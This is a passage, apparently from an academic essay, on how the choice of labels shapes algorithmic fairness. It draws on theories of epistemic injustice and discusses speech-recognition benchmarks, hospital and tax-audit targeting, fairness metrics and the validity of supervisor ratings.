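If developers added "non-binary" as a third output, the software would have to rely on stereotypes about what non-binary people look like, because nothing in a face determines how a person describes their gender. The single category would also combine people who describe themselves very differently. When Scheuerman and colleagues asked seven queer, trans or non-binary contacts for gender terms, they received more than 20, including "agender", "bigender" and "demigirl".

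The "maybe" option that Guerdan and colleagues recommend adds a category, and it works because raters know when they are unsure. A third gender option on a form likewise works because the person filling it in knows the answer. Software can't get that answer from a photograph, so giving it a third category mostly adds another kind of error.

A new category can also be dropped later, when the data is used. Scheuerman and colleagues cite research on Facebook, which gave users more ways to describe their gender but continued to sort non-binary users into two categories for advertisers. An audit of the profile page would therefore miss that a person with an accurate profile could still be listed as a man or a woman in the data advertisers used.

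Scheuerman and colleagues would prefer companies to stop classifying gender from photographs. They suggest labels such as "long hair" or "make-up" instead, as SciTechDaily reports. An annotator can check these against the picture, and they can be correct for a person of any gender. A shop could still infer from "make-up" that a customer is a woman, but the shop would be making that assumption itself, and an auditor could ask it to explain why.

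## What kind of wrong a label can do

When a hospital predicts cost instead of need, some very sick patients miss out on care. When software in a shop labels a non-binary customer as a man, the customer may lose nothing but still has reason to object. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of wrong, and three of them are relevant to labels:

- **Distributive:** people get less than their fair share of something, such as medical care or loans.
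- **Recognition:** others treat a person's identity or way of doing things as defective, or as if it did not exist.
- **Epistemic:** others wrong a person as a knower, for example by refusing to believe them because of prejudice.

The same record can involve more than one kind of wrong. Suppose a doctor dismisses a Black woman's reports of chronic pain and records no diagnosis. The doctor has wronged her as a knower. If a hospital later uses software trained on such records, the hospital may also deny her a place in a care programme, which is a distributive wrong.

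### Disbelief and missing concepts

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" and described two forms of it. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives someone's word too little credibility because of prejudice. In one of Fricker's examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed Dickie Greenleaf, but Dickie's father dismisses this as the intuition of a hysterical, lovelorn woman. In *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker (2017) stresses that the father's misjudgment is sincere. Ripley, who encouraged the father's prejudice, knows that Marge is right and so wrongs her in a different way.

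Prejudice can also keep people from being asked at all. Fricker discusses Elizabeth Anderson's example of a court that keeps using an old list of expert witnesses, all white men, because nobody has updated it. Other experts never get to testify, although no official decided to exclude them.

Hermeneutical injustice happens when people can't make sense of an important experience, or can't explain it to others, because their group has had too little influence on shared concepts. Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, gives examples that range from severe to mild. In the late 1960s Carmita Wood suffered sexual harassment at work, but the concept did not exist yet, so she could not fully understand what was happening to her until she and other women coined the term. Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, fully understands that a religious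 fanatic is stalking him and could explain it to almost anyone except the police, whose form has no box for it.

Hermeneutical injustice can happen without a perpetrator, since a police officer could try hard to understand Joe and still fail. But it does require a shortage of shared concepts, which is how Fricker distinguishes it from other kinds of ignorance. For example, British films about the Second World War left out the black soldiers who had fought in it. White audiences had the concepts to understand that such soldiers existed, so a shortage of concepts didn't cause their ignorance.

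### When a community already has the concepts

Groups with little power often develop concepts that outsiders don't share. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, gives the example of Tyler Ford, an activist who is agender, meaning they have no gender. Many people in LGBTQ+ communities understand this easily, but strangers keep trying to work out whether Ford is a man or a woman.

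Goetze argues that Ford and Carmita Wood suffer the same basic harm. At a crucial moment, either they or someone they are trying to tell cannot make sense of an important experience of theirs. Goetze then distinguishes six forms of hermeneutical injustice by who has the necessary concept. Three of the examples involve Wendy Sanford, an upper-class Republican who blamed herself for her depression after giving birth until she met feminists who knew about postpartum depression. Goetze imagined the second and third Sanford examples.

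| Form | Who has the concept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effacement | Nobody | Carmita Wood, before the term "sexual harassment" |
| Isolation | Only the person | The last member of an indigenous culture, explaining to neighbours what hunting means |
| Separation | Another group, but not the person or their own group | Sanford, before she met the feminists |
| Ghettoization | The person and their own group | Black immigrants who saw themselves as British citizens, while white Britons debated whether to "accept" them |
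| Exportation | The person and another group, but not their own | Sanford, explaining postpartum depression to her conservative husband |
| Obstruction | The person, their own group and some others | Sanford, talking to people who still resist the concept after many Americans have learned it |

On this account, a missing concept becomes an injustice only when someone has an experience they lack the concept for, or tries to explain the experience to people who lack the concept.

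Some people lack a concept because they refuse to learn it. Gaile Pohlhaus, in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), named this willful hermeneutical ignorance. It occurs when people in dominant positions refuse to acknowledge concepts that marginalized people have developed from their own experience. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a white jury convicts Tom Robinson, an innocent black man, and Pohlhaus argues that Fricker's analysis of the trial is too limited. Fricker agrees that a listener who resists new concepts out of self-interest deserves blame, but holds that listener responsible only for their own part in an injustice that is mainly structural.

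### The argument from transcripts

Choi and colleagues rely on these ideas when they call the enforcement of a single transcription convention an epistemic injustice. Their argument has four premises:

1. The choice of reference transcript determines which features of speech count as correct and which count as errors.
2. Some groups had little or no part in writing the dominant convention.
3. Other recognized conventions represent those groups' speech better.
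4. Enforcing the dominant convention costs those groups more than others.

They conclude that the injustice is hermeneutical. Because the alternatives are well known, they also call it willful ignorance.

The first premise is true, but an error in a word count differs from a failure to understand someone. A transcript without "um" usually still conveys the speaker's message. The premise is stronger when a convention removes meaning, as when a transcriber changes "she be working" to "she is working". Speakers of African American English know the difference between the two phrases, and the transcriber may not. This resembles Goetze's cases of ghettoization and obstruction.

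People with aphasia fit the second premise less well. They probably had little influence on the clean convention, but speech pathologists and researchers developed the verbatim one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that recognized conventions often come from researchers who study a community, not from its members, but still describe the case as ghettoization, which requires the speakers' own group to have the better concepts. The six people with aphasia surveyed by Mei and colleagues all preferred the clean transcript. An evaluator who switched to verbatim references without consulting people with aphasia would still exclude them.

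The third premise is clearly true, but it makes the conclusion harder to defend. Developers can buy verbatim transcripts, so they have the concept of one. If they ignore such transcripts, they fail to use a concept they have, which Fricker does not count as hermeneutical injustice. One reply is that Fricker's definition is too narrow, since Falbo (2022) argues in *Hermeneutical Injustice* that accounts centred on missing concepts leave out an important form of the injustice.

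Willful ignorance may fit better, and Choi and colleagues describe the absence of these conventions from mainstream evaluation as a "structural refusal". Habit, cost or unawareness could also explain the absence. Evidence of a refusal might be that people asked for another reference and the benchmark's managers said no without a good reason.

For the fourth premise, Choi and colleagues calculate how much a group's word error rate (WER) rises because the evaluator accepts only one convention. They take the group's WER against that convention and subtract its lowest WER against any of the three conventions.

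| Recognizer (Rev version 2) | Enforced reference | Cost for control group | Cost for non-fluent aphasia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Clean | 4.73 points | 12.91 points |
| Clean | Clean | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Verbatim | 3.68 points | 12.80 points |

As the premise says, the penalty is unequal in the first row, although the control group has one too. The difference between the groups is 8.18 points there and 9.12 points in the last row, where the evaluator enforces the convention that is supposed to suit people with aphasia. The inequality arises because people with aphasia hesitate more often, so any mismatch between the output and the reference affects more of their words, whoever wrote the convention. The premises about exclusion and penalty may therefore both be true without the exclusion causing the penalty.

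### Whether anyone disbelieves the speaker

An interviewer listened to the people in the AphasiaBank recordings. Annotators later transcribed the recordings, and a program compared the transcripts with a speech recognizer's output. None of these steps required anyone to doubt what the speakers said.

Choi and colleagues write that speakers are judged less credible because of the chosen convention. But WER measures the software's errors, not the speaker's reliability. Someone could misread the score as evidence that people with aphasia speak badly, and that would wrong them. If no one misreads it that way, an unsuitable reference only leads the evaluator to misjudge the recognizer.

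The cost calculation also shows that error rates are a poor measure of whether a speaker is heard. If a recognizer returned nothing at all for a speaker, its WER would be 100% under every convention, so the cost would be zero. Choi and colleagues accept this result because they want to isolate the effect of the convention. But in *Think Interview*, Fricker and Law discuss silencing as the most severe form of testimonial injustice, in which it is as if the person had said nothing.

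A defender could reply that an injustice can be built into an institution, as when a court's list of witnesses excludes some experts. Fricker accepts that example, but insists that testimonial injustice makes sense only in relation to possible exchanges between people. In the court example, the excluded experts could have testified and been listened to.

Toxicity labels resemble the witness list more closely than transcripts do. A company that recruits almost no annotators from a group may never ask the people who best understand remarks about that group. If this happens because the company keeps using an old pool of workers, it resembles the court that never updates its list. Separately, a majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, so it can discard a well-informed judgment even if no one is prejudiced against the person who made it.

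A label can also preserve an earlier testimonial injustice. When a doctor ignores a patient's pain out of prejudice, the resulting record looks like a healthy person's. Developers who train on that record rely on the doctor's prejudice, even if they have none themselves.

### Whether the score has to affect anything

Suppose a laboratory publishes a benchmark and nobody uses it to choose or improve a product. On a distributive view, the benchmark has harmed no one, but Fricker's account allows for wrongs without a practical loss. In an example from the interview, an angry customer wants to attack the manager of a business. You say you are the manager, but the customer is too prejudiced to believe you, so you escape unhurt. Fricker says the customer's disbelief is still an intrinsic wrong.

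The example shows that an epistemic wrong doesn't have to leave someone worse off, but it doesn't show that an unused benchmark involves one. The customer wrongs you by making a prejudiced judgment about you, and the benchmark involves no such judgment. Goetze's account doesn't apply to the benchmark either, since nobody is trying to explain an experience to it.

The case is much stronger when people have to use the product. Choi and colleagues cite research in which Black older adults described changing how they spoke so that a voice assistant would understand them. Choi and colleagues compare this to testimonial smothering, the philosopher Kristie Dotson's term for speakers holding back or altering what they say because they expect a poor reception. A faulty benchmark could contribute by leading a company to believe that its assistant works well for everyone. However, they limit their argument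 to the evaluation of recognizers, which leaves out the situations where epistemic injustice is easiest to identify.

Fricker's 2017 essay separates discriminatory epistemic injustice, which covers the testimonial and hermeneutical forms, from distributive epistemic injustice, which is getting less than a fair share of goods such as education, information or expert advice. Fricker wants the discriminatory category to stay "bounded and specific" and would classify other ways of rigging access to knowledge separately.

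Most of the harm from a bad speech benchmark is probably distributive. If developers rely on it and produce worse captions or dictation tools for some speakers, those speakers have less access to information and fewer ways to share what they know, which is unfair even if nobody misjudges their credibility.

### Measuring the gap

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to make such harms measurable. They compare a person's ideal situation, I\*, with their actual one, I:

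Δ = |I\* − I|

For testimonial injustice, I\* is how reliable a speaker is and I is how much credibility others give them. If a patient's reports of pain are right 90% of the time but a doctor believes only 60% of them, the gap is 0.3. Quaresmini and colleagues count gaps as epistemic injustice when they are systematic and result from prejudice about people's identity. The size of the gap isn't enough to show either. It would also be 0.3 for a patient who is right 60% of the time and believed 90% of the time. Quaresmini and colleagues focus on deficits and leave excess credibility for future work.

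Hermeneutical injustice is harder to express in this form. In the table of definitions by Quaresmini and colleagues, the ideal is that everyone can use all the collective resources for interpreting experience. If these resources are the concepts everyone shares, as in Fricker's account, then Carmita Wood had no deficit, because the concept she needed was missing from the shared stock. Quaresmini and colleagues also describe the ideal as the resources "available in principle". That could cover Wood's case, but in the 1960s nobody could have listed the missing concept to measure the gap. An auditor who takes the dominant label as the ideal has a similar problem.

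Once researchers have a number for each person, they can study how the numbers are distributed. Quaresmini and colleagues do this with measures borrowed from economics. The Gini index measures how unequal a distribution is, and the dissimilarity index measures how differently two groups are spread across it. Suppose four people, two in each group, receive 10, 10, 30 and 30 units of attention. The Gini index is 0.25 whoever gets the larger amounts. The dissimilarity index is 0 if each group has one person with 10 and one with 30, and 1 if one group gets both of the larger amounts.

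These measures can reveal patterns that equal opportunity misses. On a site such as LinkedIn, the software might promote the same share of good posts by men and by women every day. But promotion brings attention, which makes future promotion more likely, so a few people could still end up with most of the authority on the site.

### What the simulation shows

Quaresmini and colleagues demonstrate the measures on a simulated network of 100 people in two equal groups. People are more likely to be connected within their own group, and the groups start with opposing opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. At each of 50 steps, people form a new opinion by combining their original one with a weighted average of the opinions of those they pay attention to. In two of the three scenarios, the platform intervenes every five steps. It multiplies the influence of half the people by 1.5, then rescales everyone's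 attention to its previous total.

In one scenario the platform boosts everyone in group A, and in another it boosts 50 people chosen at random. Both boosts make attention more unequal than it is without a boost, and the random boost does so more. But only the boost for group A substantially increases the separation between the groups. A researcher who looked only at overall inequality would consider the random boost worse and miss that the other one favours group A.

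The results for opinions are harder to interpret. One measure, the total held by the top fifth of people divided by the total for the bottom fifth, was 2.67 with the boost for group A, 2.29 with the random boost and 2.33 with no boost. Quaresmini and colleagues interpret the increase as greater polarization, although they also found that the two groups' opinions became more similar.

The choice of scale may explain part of this. The measure treats an opinion of 0.8 as a larger amount of some good than an opinion of 0.2, which it isn't. Group A's opinions start near the bottom of the scale, so boosting that group pulls everyone's numbers down, and a ratio tends to rise when the numbers get smaller. For example, opinions of 0.1 and 0.3 have a ratio of 3. On a scale numbered in the opposite direction, the same opinions would be 0.9 and 0.7, with a ratio of about 1.3.

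The simulation contains no labels, and everyone in it is equally reliable, so it illustrates how the measures behave over time but doesn't test whether the choice of a label causes epistemic injustice. Quaresmini and colleagues also say that epistemic injustice can't be reduced to any distribution. In their view, it is first of all a wrong to someone as a knower, which can occur without any social or economic loss. They add that a poor proxy for credibility or understanding could hide the harm it is supposed to reveal. Their method can therefore have the same fault as the labels discussed here.

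### If it is ordinary error or unfair distribution

A sceptic could accept every fact about these cases and still reject the term "epistemic injustice". The hospital measured need badly and gave some patients too little care. The speech benchmark used a reference that didn't suit some of its purposes, and some users got worse products. On this view, measurement error and distributive injustice explain what went wrong. Choi and colleagues partly agree, since they present their case as an instance of a general mismatch between constructs and how researchers measure them.

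The sceptic is mostly right about the hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues had strong evidence that the software underestimated Black patients' needs, and they didn't have to show that anyone had disbelieved a patient. Requiring such proof would have made the bias harder to correct, because an auditor can compare costs with blood tests but can't tell from either whether a doctor ignored what a patient said.

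But the two views recommend different remedies. Suppose the hospital replaces cost with blood tests that measure kidney disease accurately in every group. Patients with kidney disease now get their fair share of places, which resolves the sceptic's complaint about them. Their doctors may still dismiss what they say about pain, because a blood test finds the disease without anyone believing the patient. Someone concerned about epistemic injustice would also want to change how doctors listen.

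The views also differ on who should choose the label. If the only problem is measurement error, outside experts could solve it by finding a more accurate label, and would need to consult the people affected only if doing so improved accuracy. If the problem is hermeneutical injustice, those people need more influence over the shared concepts, even if the experts would have chosen the same label. Fricker thinks eliminating this kind of injustice would take much greater social equality, which no benchmark can provide.

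The harms also differ in how easily they can be compensated. A company whose captions work badly for some customers could pay for human transcribers, which might fully make up for the distributive loss. It is harder to see what a shop could offer a non-binary customer whom its software labels as a man. If the shop deletes the label before anyone uses it, the customer has lost no service or money, and the sceptic would say there is nothing left to correct. The customer could reply that the shop should have asked, or should not have needed to know.

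## Comparing results across labels

An auditor can measure how much the choice of label matters without deciding what kind of wrong a bad label does. They keep the people or recordings the same, change the label and compare the results. Changing only the reference label changes the measured errors but not the system's decisions. If developers also train a new model on each label, the decisions change too.

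### The cost of enforcing one convention

Choi and colleagues change only the reference. They call the cost to a group of enforcing one convention, p\*, the Epistemic Injustice Distance (EID):

EID(g) = average over group g's utterances of [WER under p\* − lowest WER under any legitimate convention]

To compare two groups, they subtract one distance from the other:

ΔEID = EID(g) − EID(g′)

Their main example is the AphasiaBank experiment, with Rev's version 2 recognizer in verbatim mode and clean (non-verbatim) transcripts as the enforced reference.

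| Group | WER, clean reference | Lowest WER | Convention with the lowest WER | EID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.76% | 4.03% | Verbatim | 4.73 points |
| Fluent aphasia | 26.06% | 13.92% | Legal | 12.14 points |
| Non-fluent aphasia | 30.44% | 17.53% | Verbatim | 12.91 points |

For non-fluent speakers and the control group, ΔEID is 12.91 − 4.73 = 8.18 points. The ordinary gap between the two groups shrinks by the same amount, from 21.68 points with clean references to 13.50 with verbatim ones. ΔEID is therefore the part of the 21.68-point gap that would disappear if the evaluator used each group's most favourable convention, while the other 13.50 points would remain.

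### How the measure behaves

The definition uses the best convention for each utterance, but the published figures use the convention that is best for each group on average. This shortcut can lower a group's EID but can't raise it, as long as each utterance's weight is the same under every convention. Suppose a group has two utterances. One has a WER of 30% with a clean reference and 10% with a verbatim one, and the other has the reverse. Both conventions average 20%, so the shortcut gives an EID of zero. Under the definition, clean references add 20 points to the first utterance's WER and nothing to the second's, so the EID is 10 points. The published EIDs of 12.91 and 4.73 are therefore probably too low. The difference between them, 8.18, could be too low or too high, because the shortcut may have affected one group more than the other.

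Adding a convention to the list can never reduce the EID, because it can't raise the lowest WER. With only verbatim and clean transcripts, the EID for fluent aphasia would be 26.06 − 14.95 = 11.11 points, and the legal transcripts raise it to 12.14. In the extreme case, the list would include a reference identical to the recognizer's output. The lowest WER would then be zero and the EID would equal the group's entire error rate, so every mistake the recognizer made would be attributed to the convention.

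The EID can also be zero when a recognizer works badly for a group. Rev's version 3 system in non-verbatim mode has an EID of zero for every group when the evaluator enforces clean references, because its output is in the same style as those references. Its WER is still 21.61% for non-fluent speakers and 7.77% for the control group. A company could eliminate its EID by changing the style of its output, so an auditor should always report the ordinary WER gap between groups as well.

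A related measure, the hermeneutical gap, is the distance between two reference transcripts of the same speech. Choi and colleagues estimate that verbatim and clean transcripts differ by about 7% to 11% WER. A recognizer that keeps writing in one style can't get below this distance when scored against the other, but one that produced perfect clean text would score 0% against clean references. Choi and colleagues omit this condition in a conference abstract, where they write that even a perfect recognizer can't get below the gap. Their estimate also varies with the recognizer they used to align the transcripts, even though the transcripts don't change.

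The difference in EID between two groups (ΔEID) can be negative, even though neither group's EID can. For Rev's version 3 system in legal mode, Choi and colleagues report an EID of 4.89 points for the control group and 3.52 for non-fluent speakers, a ΔEID of −1.37. This would mean that clean references disadvantage the control group more, but the value may be a mistake. They also give this system's gap between the groups as 15.26 points with clean references and 14.45 with legal ones. If legal transcripts are the most favourable for both groups, as one of their tables indicates, ΔEID should be +0.81. They explain the negative value by saying that verbatim transcripts suit non-fluent speakers best, but this system's WER for those speakers is about ten points higher against verbatim references than against legal ones.

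### Which conventions belong on the list

Adding conventions to the list can raise the EID but never lower it, so the result depends heavily on Choi and colleagues' three tests for a legitimate convention: recognition, purpose and non-adversariality (nobody designed it to help or hurt a particular system). CHAT, a format for clinical and child speech, and the standards of American court reporters pass the recognition test. A rule that deleted every third word would fail the purpose test, and one that copied a system's known mistakes would fail the non-adversariality test.

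The recognition test favours institutions that already write manuals. A community's own way of writing down its speech would fail the test if no professional body had adopted it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that a fully just evaluation would include conventions developed by or with the speakers. An evaluator would have to relax the recognition test to include them.

None of the tests checks whether anyone would use the convention for the recordings in question. Choi and colleagues say this is deliberate, which is why legal transcripts of interviews about aphasia count. But a clinic that would never order a legal transcript has little reason to care that legal transcripts give its fluent patients the lowest error rate, so 11.11 points is a more useful figure for that clinic than 12.14.

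A transcriber following a legitimate convention can still produce a bad transcript. If a careless transcriber makes the same mistake as the recognizer, the lowest WER falls and the EID rises. McNamara and colleagues faced a similar problem when they allowed a recognizer's output to match either of two transcripts. Allowing a switch between transcripts at every word lowered error rates further, but would have counted "i'm guessing this is i'm imagine you had to guess" as correct. They therefore allowed switches only between whole stretches where the transcripts disagreed. With three or more transcripts, they recommend using voting or weighting to correct human errors.

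### Ranges and averages

For routine reporting, Choi and colleagues propose the WER-Range, which runs from a system's lowest WER under any legitimate convention to its highest. They oppose averaging these rates for three reasons. Equal weights imply that every convention matters equally, which is a value judgment. An average also hides the spread, since ranges of 10% to 14% and 5% to 19% can both average 12%. And a single number reinforces the impression that there is one true accuracy.

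A buyer can sometimes tell from the ranges which system to choose, especially if the evaluator publishes the result for each convention and not only the lowest and highest.

| Recognizer | Verbatim reference | Legal reference | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev version 2, verbatim | 9.81% | 10.46% | 17.38% |
| Rev version 3, verbatim | 10.60% | 11.94% | 17.83% |
| Rev version 2, non-verbatim | 16.18% | 11.46% | 9.04% |
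| Whisper | 23.85% | 20.48% | 19.19% |

The ranges of the two verbatim systems overlap almost completely, but version 2 has the lower error rate in every column, so a buyer choosing between them on accuracy doesn't need to decide which convention is best. The buyer does need to decide when comparing the two version 2 systems, because each has the lower error rate under some conventions.

A buyer choosing between those two has to say what the transcripts are for. Suppose a clinic must pick one mode, and uses 70% of its transcripts as readable records and 30% to track hesitations. With those weights, the error rate is 15.1% for the verbatim system and 11.2% for the non-verbatim one. The verbatim system would be better only if readable records made up less than about 43% of the transcripts. Although this is an average, it avoids Choi and colleagues' first objection because the clinic chose the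 weights for a stated reason. If the clinic also publishes the separate results, other buyers can apply their own weights.

Working out the gap between two groups from their separate ranges can be misleading. With the version 2 verbatim system, the range is 4.03% to 8.76% for the control group and 17.53% to 30.44% for non-fluent speakers. These ranges alone would allow a gap of anywhere from 8.77 to 26.41 points, but the actual gaps under the three conventions run only from 13.50 to 21.68. An auditor should therefore calculate the gap under each convention before reporting its range.

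### Choosing among several targets

In many systems the label also determines who gets something. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, study programmes with a fixed number of places and several reasonable targets to predict. They extend the comparison that Obermeyer and colleagues made between models trained on cost and on illness. Instead of choosing one target, a developer can combine the predictions:

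score = α₁ × prediction 1 + α₂ × prediction 2 + … + αₖ × prediction k

The weights α can't be negative and must add up to 1. The developer first puts all the predictions on a common scale.

Suppose a programme has one place and four candidates. Ana's predictions are 2 for cost and 0 for illness, Ben's are 0 and 2, Cora's are 1.2 for both, and Dev's are 0.5 for both. Ana gets the place if cost has a weight above 0.6, and Ben gets it if the weight is below 0.4. Between those weights Cora gets it, although she doesn't rank first on either target alone. Dev doesn't get it at any weight. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call the share of people whose outcome depends on the weights the multi-target ambiguity, which here is three out of four.

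With thousands of patients, nobody can try every combination of weights. Watson-Daniels and colleagues use one optimization program to find the highest and lowest rank each person could have, and another to find the smallest and largest number of people from a group that any set of weights would select.

They applied these programs to the synthetic data released with the hospital study, using total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions as targets. For nearly 5% of patients, the outcome depended on the choice of weights. They then kept one target and considered every linear model that predicted it almost as well as the best one. The choice among these models changed the outcome for only about 1% to 2% of patients. The difference may be larger than these figures suggest, because the formula they cite for the single-target figure counts only selected patients, while the multi-target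 formula counts all patients.

As in the original study, the choice of target greatly changed the share of Black patients in the top 3%, here by more than 10 percentage points. The share was highest with weights of 0.05 for total cost, 0 for avoidable cost and 0.95 for chronic conditions, which is close to using chronic conditions alone.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues designed their method for cases with no clearly preferable target. The hospital data are an awkward example because strong evidence shows that total cost is a poor label for need. Including a bad target can only increase the ambiguity, just as adding a convention can only increase the EID, so someone has to exclude bad labels before interpreting either number.

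The method also identifies people whose outcome doesn't depend on the weights. When the programme took the top 10% of patients, more than half of the places went to the same patients under all weights. The hospital could tell a patient rejected under all weights that no combination of these targets would have given them a place, which is a better justification than pointing to the one model it happened to choose.

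American tax audits show that changing the target can reverse a disparity. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated it from names and neighbourhoods in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the disparity was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. The main audit program for this group looks for people who claim too much in credits.

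Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit, keeping the number of audited claimants the same. Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants when the target was overclaimed credits, and fewer when it was total underreported tax. The largest amounts of unreported tax came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Returns from Black claimants were more likely to break the rules on which children a taxpayer can claim.

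The IRS can determine both amounts in a thorough audit, so neither target is a mismeasurement, and the disagreement is about which kind of noncompliance to pursue. Elzayn and colleagues found that targeting total underreported tax would detect more noncompliance but cost more per audit. An agency could cite those costs to defend its current target, but it could not claim that the data required that choice.

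### Recalculating the fairness criteria

An auditor can recalculate every standard criterion under each label. In the invented hiring audit, the model picked 100 of 200 people in group 1 and 70 of 200 in group 2. Suppose the company also knows who met their sales target. In group 1, 90 people met it, including 72 the model picked. In group 2, 80 people met it, including 48 the model picked.

| Quantity | Ratings: group 1 | Ratings: group 2 | Sales: group 1 | Sales: group 2 |
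|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share picked | 50% | 35% | 50% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Positive labels among the picked | 80% | 57% | 72% | 69% |
| Positive labels among the passed over | 20% | 8% | 18% | 25% |

The share picked is the same under both labels because the decisions haven't changed. Equal opportunity holds exactly for ratings and fails by 20 points for sales. The calibration gap among the people picked shrinks from 23 points for ratings to about 3 for sales. An overall measure of quality would miss these differences. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) measures the usefulness of a selection by the share of selected people who are qualified, which is 120 out of 170, or 71%, under both labels.

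The auditor's conclusion should depend on what the labels are for. If the company uses both to measure the same thing, it should investigate why they disagree. Supervisors gave good ratings to 100 people in group 1, where 90 met their sales target, but to only 50 in group 2, where 80 did. Supervisors may be underrating group 2, or group 2 may have easier sales territories, which the company could check.

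If ratings also cover teamwork, and the company values both teamwork and sales, neither label is wrong. The auditor should then report that equal opportunity holds for ratings and fails for sales. Averaging the two gaps would give 10 points, which describes neither result. Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared selection rates instead of error rates partly because it isn't clear how to weigh a high false positive rate for one target against a low one for another. A company that wants a single rule could require the gap to stay below a limit under every label, but the least relevant label could then decide the result.

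Even changing the cutoff that defines a label can affect how much a model violates fairness criteria. Hundreds of fairness papers have used the UCI Adult dataset, whose label is whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retiring Adult* that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. They reconstructed the data with actual incomes, varied the cutoff from $6,000 to $70,000, and trained a new model for each cutoff. Violations of demographic parity and equal opportunity varied substantially. With one method of enforcing demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the cutoff rose.

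Ding and colleagues retrained the model at each cutoff, so their results combine changes in the model's decisions with changes in the label used to score them. An auditor could isolate the effect of scoring by keeping one model's decisions fixed and moving only the cutoff in the reference label. This method uses recorded values, whereas a sensitivity analysis assumes some number of hidden errors.

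### Picking the flattering label

If several labels are legitimate, a developer can test them all and publish the one that makes its system look best. This danger is realistic because evaluators already have many other choices. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained 61,440 models to predict who has public health insurance and evaluated each in 28 ways, varying how they grouped people by race, whether they left out small groups, and which part of the population they tested. For 94.51% of the models, the equalized odds difference, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by at least 0.9 depending on the evaluation. They used only one label, and allowing a choice of three would have raised the number of possible evaluations per model from 28 to 84.

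*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to hide unfairness. One is to add or remove sensitive attributes, and the other is to search for a favourable metric. The paper argues that safeguards against p-hacking, the search for statistically significant results, can be adapted to the first, but that safeguards against the second are still at an early stage. Choosing a label that makes a model look fairer doesn't fit exactly into either category, because the attributes and the metric can both stay the same.

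Simson and colleagues recommend running every plausible combination of choices and examining the whole distribution of results. For labels, this means publishing the result for every label on the list, which makes a flattering choice easy to spot. But a developer can still leave an unfavourable label off the list. The non-adversariality test doesn't prevent this, because it excludes only labels that someone invented to help a system, so a developer can still choose selectively among established ones.

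### Paying for more labels

McNamara and colleagues estimate that two reference transcripts would cost about twice as much as one, and consider this an obstacle to wider use of their method. Choi and colleagues reply that a benchmark's creators pay for the transcripts once, and everyone can then reuse them. Running the recognizer costs the same however many references there are, and the extra scoring is trivial.

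They also suggest starting with several transcripts for 10% to 20% of the recordings, and expanding only if the results vary widely. The full AphasiaBank collection of English interviews has about 389 hours of speech, so three transcripts of everything would mean transcribing about 1,167 hours. One transcript of everything and two more for a tenth of it would mean about 467 hours, 20% more than transcribing everything once. But a small random sample could miss the people most affected. Only 12 of the 59 speakers in the experiment had non-fluent aphasia, so a sample of 10% to 20% would include one or two of them. An auditor should instead sample enough people from each group.

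Choi and colleagues also propose a cheaper option, which is to use simple rules to turn a verbatim transcript into a clean one. McNamara and colleagues' results suggest that such rules can only partly replace a clean transcript written by a person. After their most thorough automatic cleaning of podcast transcripts, deletions still made up 4.4% of the words, compared with 2.7% when a person wrote the clean reference. The rules missed longer repetitions and people talking over each other.

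Outside speech recognition, a second label can be much harder to obtain. Ordinary tax audits reveal unpaid tax only for the returns the IRS selected, and many examine only a few items. Elzayn and colleagues could compare labels because the IRS also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. They used nearly 72,000 of these random audits. The audits are so intensive that the IRS does few of them, and they made up about 2% of audited returns for 2014.

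## Testing and documenting the label before the audit

Many companies have only one label, so an auditor can't compare results across labels. The company can still examine that label before anyone calculates an error rate. In the invented hiring audit, the label is a supervisor's rating, so the company could ask what the rating measures, how supervisors decide on it and what employees think of it.

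### Testing supervisor ratings

Jacobs and Wallach propose testing labels with the methods social scientists use when they measure things like intelligence or political ideology. The tests cover reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) and validity (whether they measure what they are meant to measure). If supervisors always give higher ratings to employees who stay late, the ratings can be reliable and still a poor measure of performance.

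One example of low reliability is a statistical model in New York that scored teachers by changes in their students' test results. Tim Clifford, a respected teacher with over 26 years' experience, got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is very unlikely to change that much in a year. To check its own ratings, the company could ask supervisors to rate the same employees again a few weeks later. It should also ask a second supervisor to rate them independently. Jacobs and Wallach leave this second check out of their framework because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods, but it is hard to do without here because a supervisor's rating is one person's opinion.

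They divide validity into seven aspects. The last column of the table applies each one to supervisor ratings.

| Aspect | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the values look plausible? | See whether widely admired employees have high ratings |
| Content validity | Does the label cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Compare the rating form with a list of what the job involves |
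| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the construct? | Compare ratings with sales and customer reviews |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also track something else? | Compare employees with equal sales who sit near their supervisor and far away |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes that played no part in producing it? | See whether customers of highly rated employees renew their contracts more often |
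| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the construct? | See whether ratings rise after training that improves performance |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | See whether supervisors rate differently once ratings affect hiring |

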